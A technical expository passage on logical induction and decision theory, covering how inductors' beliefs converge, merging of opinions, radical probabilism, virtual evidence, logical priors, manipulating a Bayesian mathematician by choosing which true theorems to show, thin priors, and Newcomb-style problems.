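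The reason is easiest to see when each day's prices form a finite list, as they do in the algorithm's markets. Suppose a trader exploits the altered market. Its trades on the altered days can change its wealth by only a finite amount, so it could skip them and still make unlimited money. If its later trades depend on the altered prices, its program can store those prices in a finite table. The modified trader then exploits the original market too.

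Two logical inductors can therefore differ in any way for a million days. One might price "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even" at 10 cents throughout and the other at 90. The theorem about pseudorandom sequences doesn't exclude this, because the price of one sentence doesn't affect a limit over infinitely many sentences. So there is no date by which all inductors must agree, even roughly, about a particular digit.

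Early prices are arbitrary even in the inductors the algorithm builds, not only in markets where someone has deliberately ruined them. On day 1 only the first trader on the list is active, and every sentence it doesn't trade has a price of zero. The algorithm accepts any prices at which the combined trader gains at most 50 cents that day. If the first trader's only order is for at most one share of some sentence, its weighted copies together order at most half a share, so any price for that sentence is acceptable and the algorithm adopts the first one it tries.

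As in the market with two traders, the weights still matter on later days, when there are more traders and the test is stricter. Moving a program from 10th place on the list to 1,000th divides its weight by 2^990. The criterion gives no reason to prefer one order over another, and even ordering programs by length gives different lists in different programming languages.

If the axioms prove or refute a sentence, these differences shrink to zero, because both markets' prices for it go to 1 or both go to 0. No algorithm can compute in general how long that takes.

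### Sentences the axioms leave open

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, a trader that buys shares in it as they get cheaper keeps the price from settling at 0, and a trader that sells them as they get more expensive keeps it from settling at 1. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, this makes the limiting beliefs safe to condition on, because they never give probability 0 to a sentence that might later become an axiom.

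The consistency of Peano arithmetic is an example. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, an inductor for Peano arithmetic will come to price "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" close to $1 by day n. But the price of the general statement, that no proof of any length reaches a contradiction, never reaches $1. The axioms can't prove that statement if they are consistent, so its price has to leave room for both answers.

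The criterion also constrains how close these limits can be to 0 and 1, but only weakly. If k is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes out φ, then the limiting price of φ lies between C × 2^(−k) and 1 − C × 2^(−k), where C is a positive constant that can differ between inductors. For a sentence with k = 100, the lower bound is C times about 8 × 10^(−31).

Two logical inductors for the same axioms can settle on different probabilities. Suppose the language includes new symbols b1, b2, b3 and so on, each standing for a statement that the axioms don't constrain, and suppose one logical inductor's price for b1 settles at 0.6. A second market can give every sentence the price that the first gives to the same sentence with b1 replaced by "not b1". If a trader could exploit the second market, another could exploit the first by placing the corresponding orders. So the second market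 is also a logical inductor for these axioms, and its price for b1 settles at 0.4.

If the first market's price for b1 settles at exactly one half, the exchange has to involve more symbols. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of "b1 to bn are all true" stays above some fixed positive number however large n is. The limiting prices of the 2^n possible patterns of truth and falsehood for n symbols sum to 1, so for a large enough n, the all-true pattern has a limiting price above the average and some other pattern has one below it. Exchanging those two patterns produces an inductor with different limits.

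This argument depends on symbols that the axioms don't mention, so it doesn't directly apply to the statement that arithmetic is consistent. But none of the theorems above implies that two inductors converge to the same probability for that statement either.

### Merging of opinions

Bayesians also begin from different priors, but shared evidence often brings their conclusions together. This is a well-known answer to the worry that the choice of prior makes those conclusions arbitrary. Suppose two agents estimate the probability that a coin will next land heads by taking the proportion of heads among the tosses they have seen plus some imaginary ones, which is what conditioning amounts to for a common family of priors. The first agent adds one head and one tail, so it starts at 0.5. The second adds eight heads and two tails, so it starts at 0.8. After 1,000 real tosses with 600 heads, their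 forecasts are 0.600 and 0.602.

In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind. It applies to two agents that have coherent probabilities, including over infinite lists of possibilities, and condition on the same growing series of observations. If the second agent doesn't give probability 0 to anything the first thinks possible, the first should be certain in advance that their forecasts for everything the rest of the series could show will become arbitrarily close.

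The last condition matters because an agent that is certain the coin is fair gives probability 0 to every other long-run frequency, so it will still forecast 0.5 after any number of tosses. The theorem also gives no single number of tosses that is enough for every prior. An agent that began with 8,000 imaginary heads and 2,000 imaginary tails would still forecast 0.78 after those 1,000 tosses.

Logical inductors resemble these Bayesians in some ways. Two of them can disagree for an arbitrarily long time, but they come to agree on questions that the incoming information settles. The deductive process never settles sentences that the axioms leave open. The Bayesian theorem wouldn't guarantee agreement on those sentences either, because it covers only what the observations could eventually show.

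The theorem also doesn't apply to a logical inductor's daily prices, which needn't be coherent and don't change by conditioning. It could apply to the limits, since those are probability distributions. Whether the theorem's last condition holds for them is closely related to Scott Garrabrant's question of whether the limits of any two universal inductors dominate each other. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that is shown no theorems and is a full probability distribution at every stage, in this case over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. One distribution dominates another if, for some fixed ε > 0, it gives every finite string at least ε times the probability that the other does.

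If the limits of any two logical inductors dominate each other, neither limit can give probability 0 to anything the other gives positive probability. Two agents that started from these limits and conditioned on the same string, one bit at a time, would then expect their forecasts to merge. Garrabrant and colleagues show that every such limit dominates the universal semimeasure, the mixture of hypotheses behind Solomonoff's predictor. They also prove that the semimeasure does not dominate every limit in return, partly because the limits give some probability to complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic and the semimeasure gives them none. The semimeasure therefore can't be used as a link to prove that any two limits dominate each other, and the question appears to be still open. A positive answer would apply only to the limits, which no inductor reaches on any day.

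Demski thinks two logical inductors need not trust each other in general, even if one has been running for vastly longer. He says they will eventually have reason to trust each other on empirical matters where they get enough feedback, though he notes that this relies on an unpublished theorem. For undecidable sentences, he sees no reason for one to regard the other's reasoning as good. This is plausible because a trader that copied the other inductor's prices on those sentences would never be proved right or wrong.

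## Why there is no single real prior over logical facts

A Bayesian agent's beliefs at any moment are one starting distribution conditioned on everything the agent has observed. The order of the observations makes no difference, and the agent can work out what it would believe without one of them. If it has conditioned on E1, E2 and E3, it can leave out E2 by going back to the starting distribution and conditioning on E1 and E3 alone. It has to keep a copy of that distribution, because conditioning sets some probabilities to zero and their earlier values can't be recovered from the result.

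A logical inductor can keep copies of its old prices too, but its first prices and the theorems it has received don't determine its later prices. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen shows this in *Open problem* with a universal inductor, which receives no theorems. He conditions it on enough axioms of arithmetic to define pi, exponentiation and the numbers involved, and considers the probabilities it gives for the 10^100th binary digit of pi. On day 10 it will give each answer about 50% at best, since nobody could have computed the digit by then. On day 10^100 it will give one answer a probability close to 1, even though the axioms are the same, because traders will have worked out the digit and bet on it.

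So there is no piece of evidence to leave out. You can condition the later distribution on different axioms, but you can't sensibly use it to work out what the inductor would have believed if the calculation had come out the other way. The counterfactual mugging raises that question when Omega uses a digit of pi. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists this as one of the two obstacles. He says a Bayesian could handle such a problem by returning to its prior, but an inductor's beliefs don't take the form of a prior updated on evidence.

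### Radical probabilism

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had long argued that a rational change of belief need not be conditioning. He called this view radical probabilism, and seems to have started developing it in his doctoral thesis in the 1950s. He had in mind cases such as looking at a piece of cloth in dim light and becoming 80% sure that it is red, rather than mathematical ones. To reach 80% by conditioning, you would have to become certain of some proposition that accounts for that number, and Jeffrey doubted that you could name one.

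His first proposal was a rule for this situation. If your probability for A changes to c, your new probability for any B should be

c × P(B given A) + (1 − c) × P(B given not-A).

Suppose you are 80% sure that a piece of cloth is red (c = 0.8). If red cloth has a 90% chance of being from the shop you are looking for and other cloth has a 10% chance, your new probability that this cloth is from that shop is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. When you are certain the cloth is red (c = 1), the rule is ordinary conditioning.

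A Bayesian engineer could fairly reply that a robot unsure of the cloth's colour can still be certain of the message its camera sent, and can condition on that. This doesn't help with Benson-Tilsen's digit, because the inductor received no message between day 10 and day 10^100.

Jeffrey's rule still assumes that P(B given A) stays the same when P(A) changes, but Jeffrey didn't think rationality required even that. For example, someone who read a convincing proof that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check would have to rethink a great deal, and couldn't predict what they would end up believing.

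There is a Dutch book argument against changing your mind this freely. The walker with the umbrella assigns probability 0.25 to dark clouds and 0.6 to rain given dark clouds. Suppose the walker plans to lower the probability of rain to 0.4 on seeing dark clouds. Before dawn, a bookie sells the walker two tickets. The first costs $60, pays $100 if the clouds are dark and it rains, and refunds the $60 if the sky is clear. The second costs $5 and pays $20 if the clouds are dark. Both prices are fair by the walker's current probabilities. If the sky is clear, the walker gets the $60 back and is down $5. If the clouds are dark, the walker collects $20 on the second ticket, sells the first back at its new price of $40, and is again down $5.

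The bookie has to know in advance that the walker will move down to 0.4. If the walker might instead move up to 0.8, the bookie could end up buying that ticket back for $80. The argument shows only that an agent who can predict its own response to an observation should plan to condition on it. It doesn't apply to someone who can't predict what another hour of calculation will lead them to think. A logical inductor's prices come from a fixed program, so a bookie with enough computing power could predict them, but the logical induction criterion protects only against efficient traders.

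Radical probabilism still constrains how beliefs change. In the version that logical induction makes precise, beliefs have to settle down eventually, and today's probability has to match the expected later probability in the long run. Conditioning doesn't guarantee that beliefs settle. Demski gives the example of an agent that considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one third of the time or two thirds of the time, and starts by giving each a probability of one half. The coin is in fact fair. Whenever heads and tails have come up equally often, the agent again gives each hypothesis one half, and the next toss moves those probabilities to one third and two thirds. With a fair coin this almost certainly happens infinitely often, so the agent never settles. As a Bayesian would point out, the prior should have included a fair coin, but the agent's method gives it no way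 to discover this. A trader could profit from the swings, so a logical inductor would damp them.

On Jeffrey's view, a radical probabilist can in effect revise their beliefs as if they had started from a different prior. Their actual prior therefore explains little about what they think now, and the process of revision explains more.

### Virtual evidence

One reply is that every change of belief can be treated as conditioning on invented evidence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl favoured a method of this kind, now known as virtual evidence. The agent can update without a proposition describing what it learned, as long as it has a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one answer than under the other.

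Demski illustrates the method with an artefact that may have come from aliens. Your initial odds are 3 to 1 that it was made on Earth. A metallurgist runs tests you don't understand and reports that the results are four times as likely if it was made on Earth. An anthropologist studies the decoration and reports that it is twice as likely if aliens made the artefact. If the two judgments are independent, you multiply 3/1 by 4/1 by 1/2 and get odds of 6 to 1 that it was made on Earth.

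Virtual evidence also avoids a defect of Jeffrey's rule, which is that the result can depend on the order of the updates. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 0.5 and have the same truth value with probability 0.8. If you use Jeffrey's rule to set B to 0.6 and then A to 0.6, A ends at 0.6 and B at about 0.62. In the opposite order, A ends at about 0.62 and B at 0.6. With virtual evidence, as with ordinary conditioning, the order doesn't matter. If you multiply the odds of each by 3/2, both end at about 0.66 in either order.

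Any change from a distribution P to a distribution Q can take this form, as long as Q gives no probability to anything that P ruled out. Multiplying the probability of each possibility w by Q(w)/P(w) turns P into Q. For example, an inductor that moves from 0.5 to 0.7 on a sentence makes the same change as a Bayesian who receives evidence favoring the sentence by 7 to 3.

But this doesn't supply a prior that anyone could use. You had the metallurgist's ratio before you knew your final odds. An inductor uses the first acceptable prices that its search finds. When it moves to 0.7, we work out the ratio of 7 to 3 afterwards by comparing the new price with the old one. The inductor hadn't calculated beforehand how any proposition bears on the question.

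The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that some authors treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by a ratio. Doing so would make it less strange to condition on something that never had a probability of its own. But the agent would still need to have held the conditional probability before the change, and an inductor did not hold it.

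The redescription also fits too many cases. Suppose an agent now gives "the digit is even" odds of 9 to 1. It may have started at 1 to 1 and received virtual evidence of 9 to 1, or started at 1 to 9 and received virtual evidence of 81 to 1. Nothing in its present beliefs favours either account. Even the effect of a drug that scrambled someone's opinions could be described equally well as conditioning, with evidence chosen to fit. So even when we know an agent's history of beliefs, describing it with virtual evidence doesn't show which point was the start.

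### A stage of the inductor

The inductor's prices on day 1 are the simplest candidate for the real prior. They come before any calculation, so they reflect no logical facts, whether awkward or useful, and they are largely arbitrary. To compare paying Omega with refusing, an agent needs beliefs that connect "I pay when asked" with "Omega's program predicts that I pay", but on day 1 no trader has placed the bets that would connect them.

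You could use the prices from a day when the inductor has sensible opinions about programs and policies but hasn't yet worked out the digit. This is the reasoning behind letting an early stage choose the agent's policy. Benson-Tilsen attributes a similar idea to the researcher Paul Christiano and calls it a "small" prior, a finite state of belief that the agent computes once and then uses to decide everything else, including which calculations to run next. An agent built this way has no later beliefs that could overrule the early ones, so it won't come into conflict with itself.

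Benson-Tilsen finds this stability somewhat trivial. All you can say about such an agent is that it does whatever seemed best at one particular stage. The theory of logical induction gives no rule for choosing that stage, and the choice matters because at any stage the inductor has already learned some facts and not others. There is also no stage that separates general competence from knowledge of particular digits. The same traders supply both, and one that can calculate the digit may do so long before others have learned what Omega's program does. But Benson-Tilsen allows that a small prior would be good enough if it could learn from later computations and its designers understood it well.

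A commenter under the post gives another reason to be wary of any finite stage. Some traders may be strategies for influencing what the agent does, and they could accept losses on a few predictions to push it towards a particular decision. The criterion bounds the damage over the whole history but doesn't prevent it at the particular stage someone chooses.

### The universal inductor

Garrabrant designed universal inductors with this problem in mind. They receive no theorems, so they seem not to have learned any mathematics. To study arithmetic, you condition on its axioms, and you can undo this by removing them. An agent could use the distribution from before any conditioning to calculate the expected utility of each policy, choose the best policy, and then apply it to whatever theorems it receives.

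He tried to build a decision theory this way and reported that the attempt failed. A universal inductor starts out uncertain about which axioms are true of the infinite string of 0s and 1s it is predicting, which is different from being uncertain about what a given program will output. A powerful universal inductor that sees a string beginning like the binary digits of pi will predict the rest of the digits, even if it has been told nothing about circles or arithmetic, because a short program generates them and some trader runs that program.

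The agent needs to consider a string that matches pi up to the digit Omega chose and then differs. A program for that string has to specify where the change occurs as well as how to compute pi. For the 87,653rd digit, that typically takes about 17 extra bits, since 2^17 is 131,072. In a mixture of programs like Solomonoff's, each extra bit halves the weight, so the altered string would get very roughly a hundred-thousandth of the weight of the true one. An agent with those odds would refuse to pay Omega because it had already computed the digit, a result it was supposed to set aside.

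Removing the axioms doesn't remove what the traders have calculated. An early stage of a universal inductor wouldn't yet have found the pattern, but the agent would again have to choose a stage. Garrabrant concluded that choosing a policy as if ignorant of which axioms hold was mostly a distraction from choosing one as if ignorant of the results of computations. One reader thought this too harsh, because uncertainty about complete theories had been a useful analogy for uncertainty about long calculations, even if researchers no longer needed it.

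### Distributions over impossible worlds

An older strategy keeps conditioning as the rule for updating but changes what counts as possible. I. J. Good argued that thinking alone can properly change a probability. Hacking let a person treat anything as possible until they find it to be impossible. In 1983, the philosopher Daniel Garber added sentences of the form "A entails B" to the agent's language and allowed the agent to be unsure of them, just as it can be unsure about the weather.

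This gives a neat treatment of Einstein and Mercury. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist who already knows about Mercury's orbit has the following probabilities before doing the calculation:

| | General relativity entails the orbit | General relativity doesn't entail the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| General relativity is true | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| General relativity is false | 0.05 | 0.65 |

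The physicist first gives the theory a probability of 0.3. After proving the entailment, the physicist conditions on it, which raises the theory's probability to 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. Everything in the right-hand column was logically impossible all along, but the physicist had assigned it a probability, so there is a prior to return to.

The physicist's table has only four entries. A prior over all of mathematics needs a rule for filling in infinitely many. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) proposes one that builds theories at random. The process draws sentences one after another from a simple grammar that makes shorter ones more likely, and it discards any that contradict the sentences it has kept. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the process eventually keeps it. A provable sentence can never contradict a consistent collection, so the process will eventually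 keep it, and its prior probability is 1.

The ideal version of the prior is therefore logically omniscient and leaves no uncertainty about digits of pi. Nobody can compute it exactly, because no algorithm can determine in general whether a collection of sentences is consistent, so Demski gives a way to approximate it. A program generates random theories, extending each until it contains either A or not-A, spends a limited time checking them for contradictions, and counts how often A appears. It repeats this with ever longer checks. The early estimates allow both answers about a digit, but they improve through further computation rather than conditioning. An agent that used them as its prior would again have to specify a stage of the calculation.

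If you replace a prior's test for contradictions with the weak test that logical inductors apply to possible worlds, the prior can give theorems probabilities below 1, and you can update it by conditioning on them. It then gives some probability to impossible worlds until you condition on theorems that rule them out.

This construction is not the only reasonable one. Demski's suggested grammar generates the number that labels a symbol one digit at a time, with a 1 in 11 chance for each digit and for stopping, so a symbol labelled 7 is eleven times as likely as one labelled 77. Another grammar would give other probabilities. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a modified version, developed by Benja Fallenstein, Demski and a colleague, that draws whole programs for listing sentences instead of single sentences. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues, in a proof sketch with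 an acknowledged gap, that this version lacks the good properties of Solomonoff's predictor on ordinary empirical data. *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* instead uses the probabilities that would get the best accuracy score if an adversary decided which sentences were true. Its author rates this approach below both versions of Demski's prior.

### Leading a mathematician with true theorems

Demski described another weakness of these priors in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. Someone who chooses which theorems to show a Bayesian mathematician, and in what order, can push the mathematician's confidence in an open question as high or as low as they like without saying anything false.

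The simplest version of the proof is due mainly to Garrabrant. Suppose the mathematician's prior is computable, respects the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if", and gives every theorem of Peano arithmetic some positive probability. Let x be any sentence the mathematician is unsure of. Some theorem t must have a probability of at most one half given x. Otherwise, every theorem would have a probability above one half given x, and every sentence that arithmetic refutes would have one below. Anyone could then use the prior to separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no algorithm that always gives an answer can do.

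Suppose the mathematician now sees a proof of "if x then t", which is a theorem because t is one. Conditioning on it removes the possibilities in which x is true and t is false, which made up at least half of the probability of x, and keeps all those in which x is false. For example, if x has a probability of 0.5, split into 0.2 with t and 0.3 without, conditioning lowers it to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. The new distribution meets the same conditions as the old one, so the step can be repeated. Ten rounds divide the odds of x by at least 1,024. The same method applied to not-x raises the probability of x.

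Something like this can happen to honest people. Demski mentions the Banach–Tarski paradox, the theorem that you can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. The theorem follows from the axiom of choice, and learning this may reasonably make someone doubt the axiom. A manipulator would keep finding consequences that seem doubtful to the mathematician, even though each is a theorem.

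The manipulator can keep swinging the mathematician's beliefs even though conditioning doesn't depend on order. Any finite list of theorems leads to the same beliefs whatever order they came in, but the list never ends. At any moment the manipulator can have shown far more of the theorems that count against x, and can then overcompensate with theorems that favour it. The swings can go on forever if arithmetic never settles x. If it does, the mathematician may still be confidently wrong until the proof arrives.

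Demski was less worried about manipulators than about mathematicians misleading themselves through the order in which they happened to search for proofs. Someone suggested to him that the mistake is ignoring where the theorems come from. If you watch a person take balls out of a pit, your conclusions should depend on whether they choose at random or pick out the red ones. Similarly, a mathematician who understood the manipulator's strategy would discount the evidence. That diagnosis seems right, but Demski said he hadn't found a good way to build it into the prior.

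He had hoped to rescue conditioning because an agent that expects to revise its mathematical beliefs in some other way may want to replace that method in advance, since conditioning looks better by its present beliefs. He tried having the agent condition on the statement that a sentence has a proof, instead of on the sentence itself, but found that the agent could still be manipulated. He had based this approach on GLS, a logic of provability, and in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* he called his choice of that model "highly questionable".

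### Eisenstat's construction

In *An Untrollable Mathematician*, Demski presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that avoids the problem. It starts from the same random process, with the weak test for contradictions, but treats the order in which sentences are drawn as the order in which they will be announced. When the mathematician sees a proof of "if x then t" as the fifth theorem, it conditions on the statement that the fifth announcement is "if x then t", which is more specific than the statement that "if x then t" is true.

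The mathematician always expects the next announcement to be a fresh draw from the same distribution. Suppose that distribution gives x and not-x a chance of 0.001 each. As long as neither has been settled, x could come up next, so its probability is at least 0.001, whatever theorems have already been announced. By the same reasoning about not-x, the probability of x is at most 0.999.

The mathematician's probabilities also converge. Take a sentence x that the announcements never settle, and put it in a large finite collection of such sentences. After enough announcements, the mathematician has heard every logical connection among them that it will ever hear. If the collection is large enough, the mathematician will be almost certain that a sentence drawn from it will settle x before any sentence from outside does. New theorems about sentences outside the collection therefore have almost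 no effect on the probability of x. The final probability depends on which theorems the world eventually announces but not on their order.

So an explicit prior over logical facts can learn by conditioning and still behave well in the long run. But the limits on manipulation are loose. The chances of all the sentences in the starting distribution sum to 1, so at most 100 of them can have a chance of 0.01 or more. For every other sentence, the guarantee allows probabilities below 1% while the question is open. The mathematician also never learns that someone is choosing the theorems. Even after a thousand announcements that all count against x, it still expects the next to be a random draw. Logical inductors have stronger guarantees about patterns, and Demski continued to regard them as the standard to beat.

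The starting distribution is a free choice here as well. It affects the probabilities of undecided sentences even in the limit, so two mathematicians who use Eisenstat's method with different grammars may disagree about them permanently.

### Thin priors

Benson-Tilsen describes what an agent that chooses policies in advance would need from a prior. The agent should be able to compute the prior more and more precisely without absorbing further logical facts, meaning that the extra computation shouldn't start lowering the probability of worlds in which those facts are false. For example, if a first calculation gives "the digit is even" a probability of 0.50, a longer one might correct that to 0.503, but it shouldn't move it to 0.98 by working out the digit along the way.

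The prior should also contain enough information about the consequences of policies for the agent to choose between them, and the agent should be able to use the results of any later computations. Benson-Tilsen calls such a prior "thin", a name he credits to a colleague. Unlike a small prior, which is fixed after one calculation, a thin prior can be refined indefinitely.

The simplest thin prior would be a fixed probability distribution over worlds, many of them impossible, and the agent would condition it on the outputs of programs. Benson-Tilsen also considers a more general form, a rule that takes any list of program outputs, true or false, and returns the agent's best guess about a world in which the programs produced them. This amounts to a fixed distribution if the guesses for longer lists always follow from those for shorter ones by the ratio rule. They might not, because "what would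 be true if this program had output 1" could be a question about cause and effect instead of evidence.

The requirements conflict. To predict what Omega will do, the agent has to reason about Omega's program, and that reasoning is itself computation. The prior has to include the results of some computations and exclude others, even though the two may share steps. Benson-Tilsen asks how anyone can reason about a thought process without carrying out some of it, and compares the problem with a familiar one in statistics. The maximum-entropy distribution incorporates the known facts about where you are in a space of possibilities and adds as little else as possible, but nobody has an equally clear notion of adding no logical information.

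Eisenstat's construction nearly meets the first requirement. A program can compute its probabilities to any accuracy by checking only the simple kind of consistency, without determining the digits of pi. The construction is much worse at predicting consequences. To conclude that paying leads to a reward, the mathematician would have to trace Omega's program step by step, and before anyone announces theorems about that program, the prior contains little more than the grammar's frequencies.

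A thin prior could have some mathematics built in from the beginning. The agent would then never pay Omega over those facts, but it wouldn't have changed its mind about them either, and Benson-Tilsen regards only the changes as a problem. Building facts in makes the prior easier to construct but harder to single out, because someone has to decide which facts to include. Benson-Tilsen suspects that what counts as a good thin prior may depend partly on human judgment and so may not be a purely mathematical question. A commenter agreed that this may be true of a "correct" prior but thought it should be possible to find one that is not actively bad.

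### What "the prior" could still mean

The word "prior" still has its ordinary meaning here. An inductor's prices on day 500 are its prior for what it computes on day 501. Specifying the day makes the prior definite, but doesn't give a reason for choosing that day.

Together with the deductive process, the algorithm's weighted list of traders and its order of searching for prices determine every later price, just as a Bayesian's prior and the evidence determine every later probability. You could instead call the weighted list and search order the real prior, but a trader's weight isn't a probability that anything is true. Several traders may each be right about part of a question, and you can't get the expected utility of paying Omega from the weights until the market has run and produced prices.

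The philosophical notion of an ur-prior seems better suited to the task. An ur-prior is a set of probabilities that represents an agent's standards for judging evidence, though the agent need never have held those probabilities as its beliefs. The agent is rational if its beliefs at each moment equal the ur-prior conditioned on all the evidence it has at that moment. Some philosophers think there is one correct ur-prior, which a perfectly rational agent with no evidence would adopt, and others let each agent have its own. The notion is useful because it also applies to people who have forgotten things. Their beliefs can fit the ur-prior even when conditioning yesterday's beliefs couldn't have produced them.

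An ur-prior assigns a claim exactly one probability for each body of evidence. Benson-Tilsen's universal inductor has the same evidence on day 10 and day 10^100 but assigns different probabilities to the digit's possible values, so at most one of these assignments can match a given ur-prior. If the ur-prior obeys the usual rules of probability, it assigns the digit's true value a probability of 1 once you condition on the axioms of arithmetic, so the day 10 assignment is a mistake. Someone who accepts this could say that there is a real prior over logical facts, and that it contains no uncertainty about digits. An agent that used this prior to decide whether to pay Omega would have to know the digit already, and would gain nothing by ignoring that knowledge.

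The alternative is to count the results of calculations as evidence. The ur-prior then has to include impossible worlds, and Demski's weakened prior, Eisenstat's prior and any future thin prior are all candidates. We can't use the inductor's history to choose between them, because virtual evidence can turn any starting distribution that rules nothing out into the inductor's later beliefs.

The lack of a single real prior matters even to a subjective Bayesian, who already accepts that reasonable people start from different priors. Each of those people still has one particular prior. A logical inductor has a different set of prices for each day it has run, and a policy can be worth adopting according to one day's prices but not another's.

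## Better under every prior, or better under one

An agent whose probabilities change from day to day can still compare two policies using one day's probabilities, or it can check whether the probabilities from many days give the same answer. Sometimes it doesn't need probabilities at all, because one policy does better however the uncertain facts turn out. People who write that paying Omega is better don't always specify which comparison they made.

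### Three ways for one policy to beat another

Take an agent that is unsure which of several states the world is in, and whose choice of policy doesn't change how likely each state is. For each state s, let D(s) be the utility of policy A in that state minus the utility of policy B. Under a prior p, A beats B if

Σ p(s) × D(s) > 0.

This is the usual comparison of expected utilities, and the answer can change with p.

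A stronger claim is that A beats B under every prior in a stated set. An even stronger claim is that A dominates B, which means that A does at least as well in every state and better in some. Dominance is defined without probabilities, but it implies that A beats B under every prior that gives each state some probability. If B is better in even one state, a prior with enough weight on that state favours B.

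In the counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying gains $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails, so neither policy dominates. If p is the prior probability of heads, paying is better when

10,000p > 100(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 1/101, or just under 1%. The threshold is low because Omega offers a hundred times what it asks for. Someone who thought the coin landed heads one time in ten would still expect to gain $910 by paying. Someone who thought it landed heads one time in 200 would expect to lose $49.50.

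When no single p seems right, philosophers and economists who study imprecise probabilities represent an agent's opinion by a set of probability distributions. Under the unanimity rule, the agent ranks A above B only if A has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. If you are confident only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, paying is worth between $3,940 and $5,960, so you rank paying above refusing. Checking the two ends is enough because the expected gain is linear in p. If your set extends down to 0.005, you rank neither policy above the other. This differs from indifference, because an extra dollar for refusing would decide the matter if you were indifferent, but changes nothing here.

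For an agent that uses logical induction, the set could contain the probabilities from many days. The agent doesn't have to choose a single day, but it does have to decide which days to include, and the unanimity rule doesn't help with that. The rule also doesn't settle whether to choose updatelessly. Once you condition on tails, every distribution in the set favours refusing, so if the set includes even one of the agent's opinions from after the toss, it can't unanimously favour paying.

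### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in 1969. A predictor has already put either $1,000,000 or nothing in an opaque box. A transparent box next to it holds $1,000. You can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor put in the million only if it predicted that you would take the opaque box alone, and nothing you do now will change what is inside.

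Causal decision theorists sort the possibilities by what the opaque box contains:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in each column, so it dominates, and it is better under every prior about the contents. People who favour taking one box sort the possibilities by whether the prediction was right:

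| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither choice dominates. If the predictor is right with probability q whichever choice you make, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q). Taking one box is better when q is above 0.5005, which is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

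The two tables describe the same payments. The disagreement is over which facts you may treat as independent of your choice. Your choice doesn't cause the box to be full or empty, but the predictor decided whether to fill it by working out how you would choose. So "better under every prior" means little until someone specifies what the prior assigns probabilities to.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show the same thing with a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so a causal reasoner defects whatever p is. Soares and Fallenstein object that the copy can't act differently from the agent, so the only possible outcomes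 are 2 each and 1 each. They would also cooperate with an opponent who matches their choice 90% of the time, where cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 1.2. The two are equal when the opponent matches 75% of the time, which is a much higher threshold than in Newcomb's problem.

The claim that one box is better under every prior therefore covers only priors on which the predictor is good enough, and a single figure for accuracy can be misleading. If nine people in ten take both boxes and the predictor always predicts that people will take both, it is right 90% of the time. But the opaque box is always empty, so anyone who takes it alone gets $1,000 less than they would by taking both. One box is better only if two probabilities add up to more than 1.001: the probability that the predictor would be right about you if you took one box, and the probability that it would be right if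 you took both.

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) proves a related result, that the player's best choice depends on her prior about the additional data the predictor has. She should prefer both boxes if she doesn't expect those data to reduce the predictor's uncertainty about her enough, and one box if she thinks they make the predictor almost omniscient.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem, you have far more computing power than the predictor, so you can run its program yourself and find out what it predicted. Once you know whether the opaque box is full, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, so you take both. But the predictor can predict that you will do this, so it has left the opaque box empty. You would have received $1 million if you had ignored your simulation, or never run it, and taken only the opaque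 box.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives Vladimir Slepnev's formal version of the problem. The agent and the predictor are both programs that search for proofs. The predictor checks proofs only up to a certain length, but it uses the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. It fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box. The agent uses only Peano arithmetic but can search all proofs in that system. It looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and it takes the first action for which it finds one.

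Peano arithmetic can prove how any finite calculation ends, so the agent can prove what the predictor did. If the predictor filled the box, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and takes both. If the predictor left it empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and again takes both. All this has a short proof from the predictor's axioms, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

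The result changes if the two programs swap methods. The predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the agent searches only short proofs from the axioms of set theory. The agent can prove that the box is full exactly when it takes one box. It finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and no proof that anything yields more, so it takes one box and gets the million.

A commenter thought the agent in the failed version was arguably right to take both boxes, because its axioms can't show that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it doesn't know that the predictor reasons well. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would yield nothing rather than a million.

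When the agent simulates the predictor, it learns a logical fact without observing anything new, and learning that fact makes it choose worse than it would have at an earlier stage of its reasoning. To choose better at that earlier stage, it would only have needed to expect the prediction to match its choice often enough, not to have an accurate probability that the box is full.

### All-upside and mixed-upside cases

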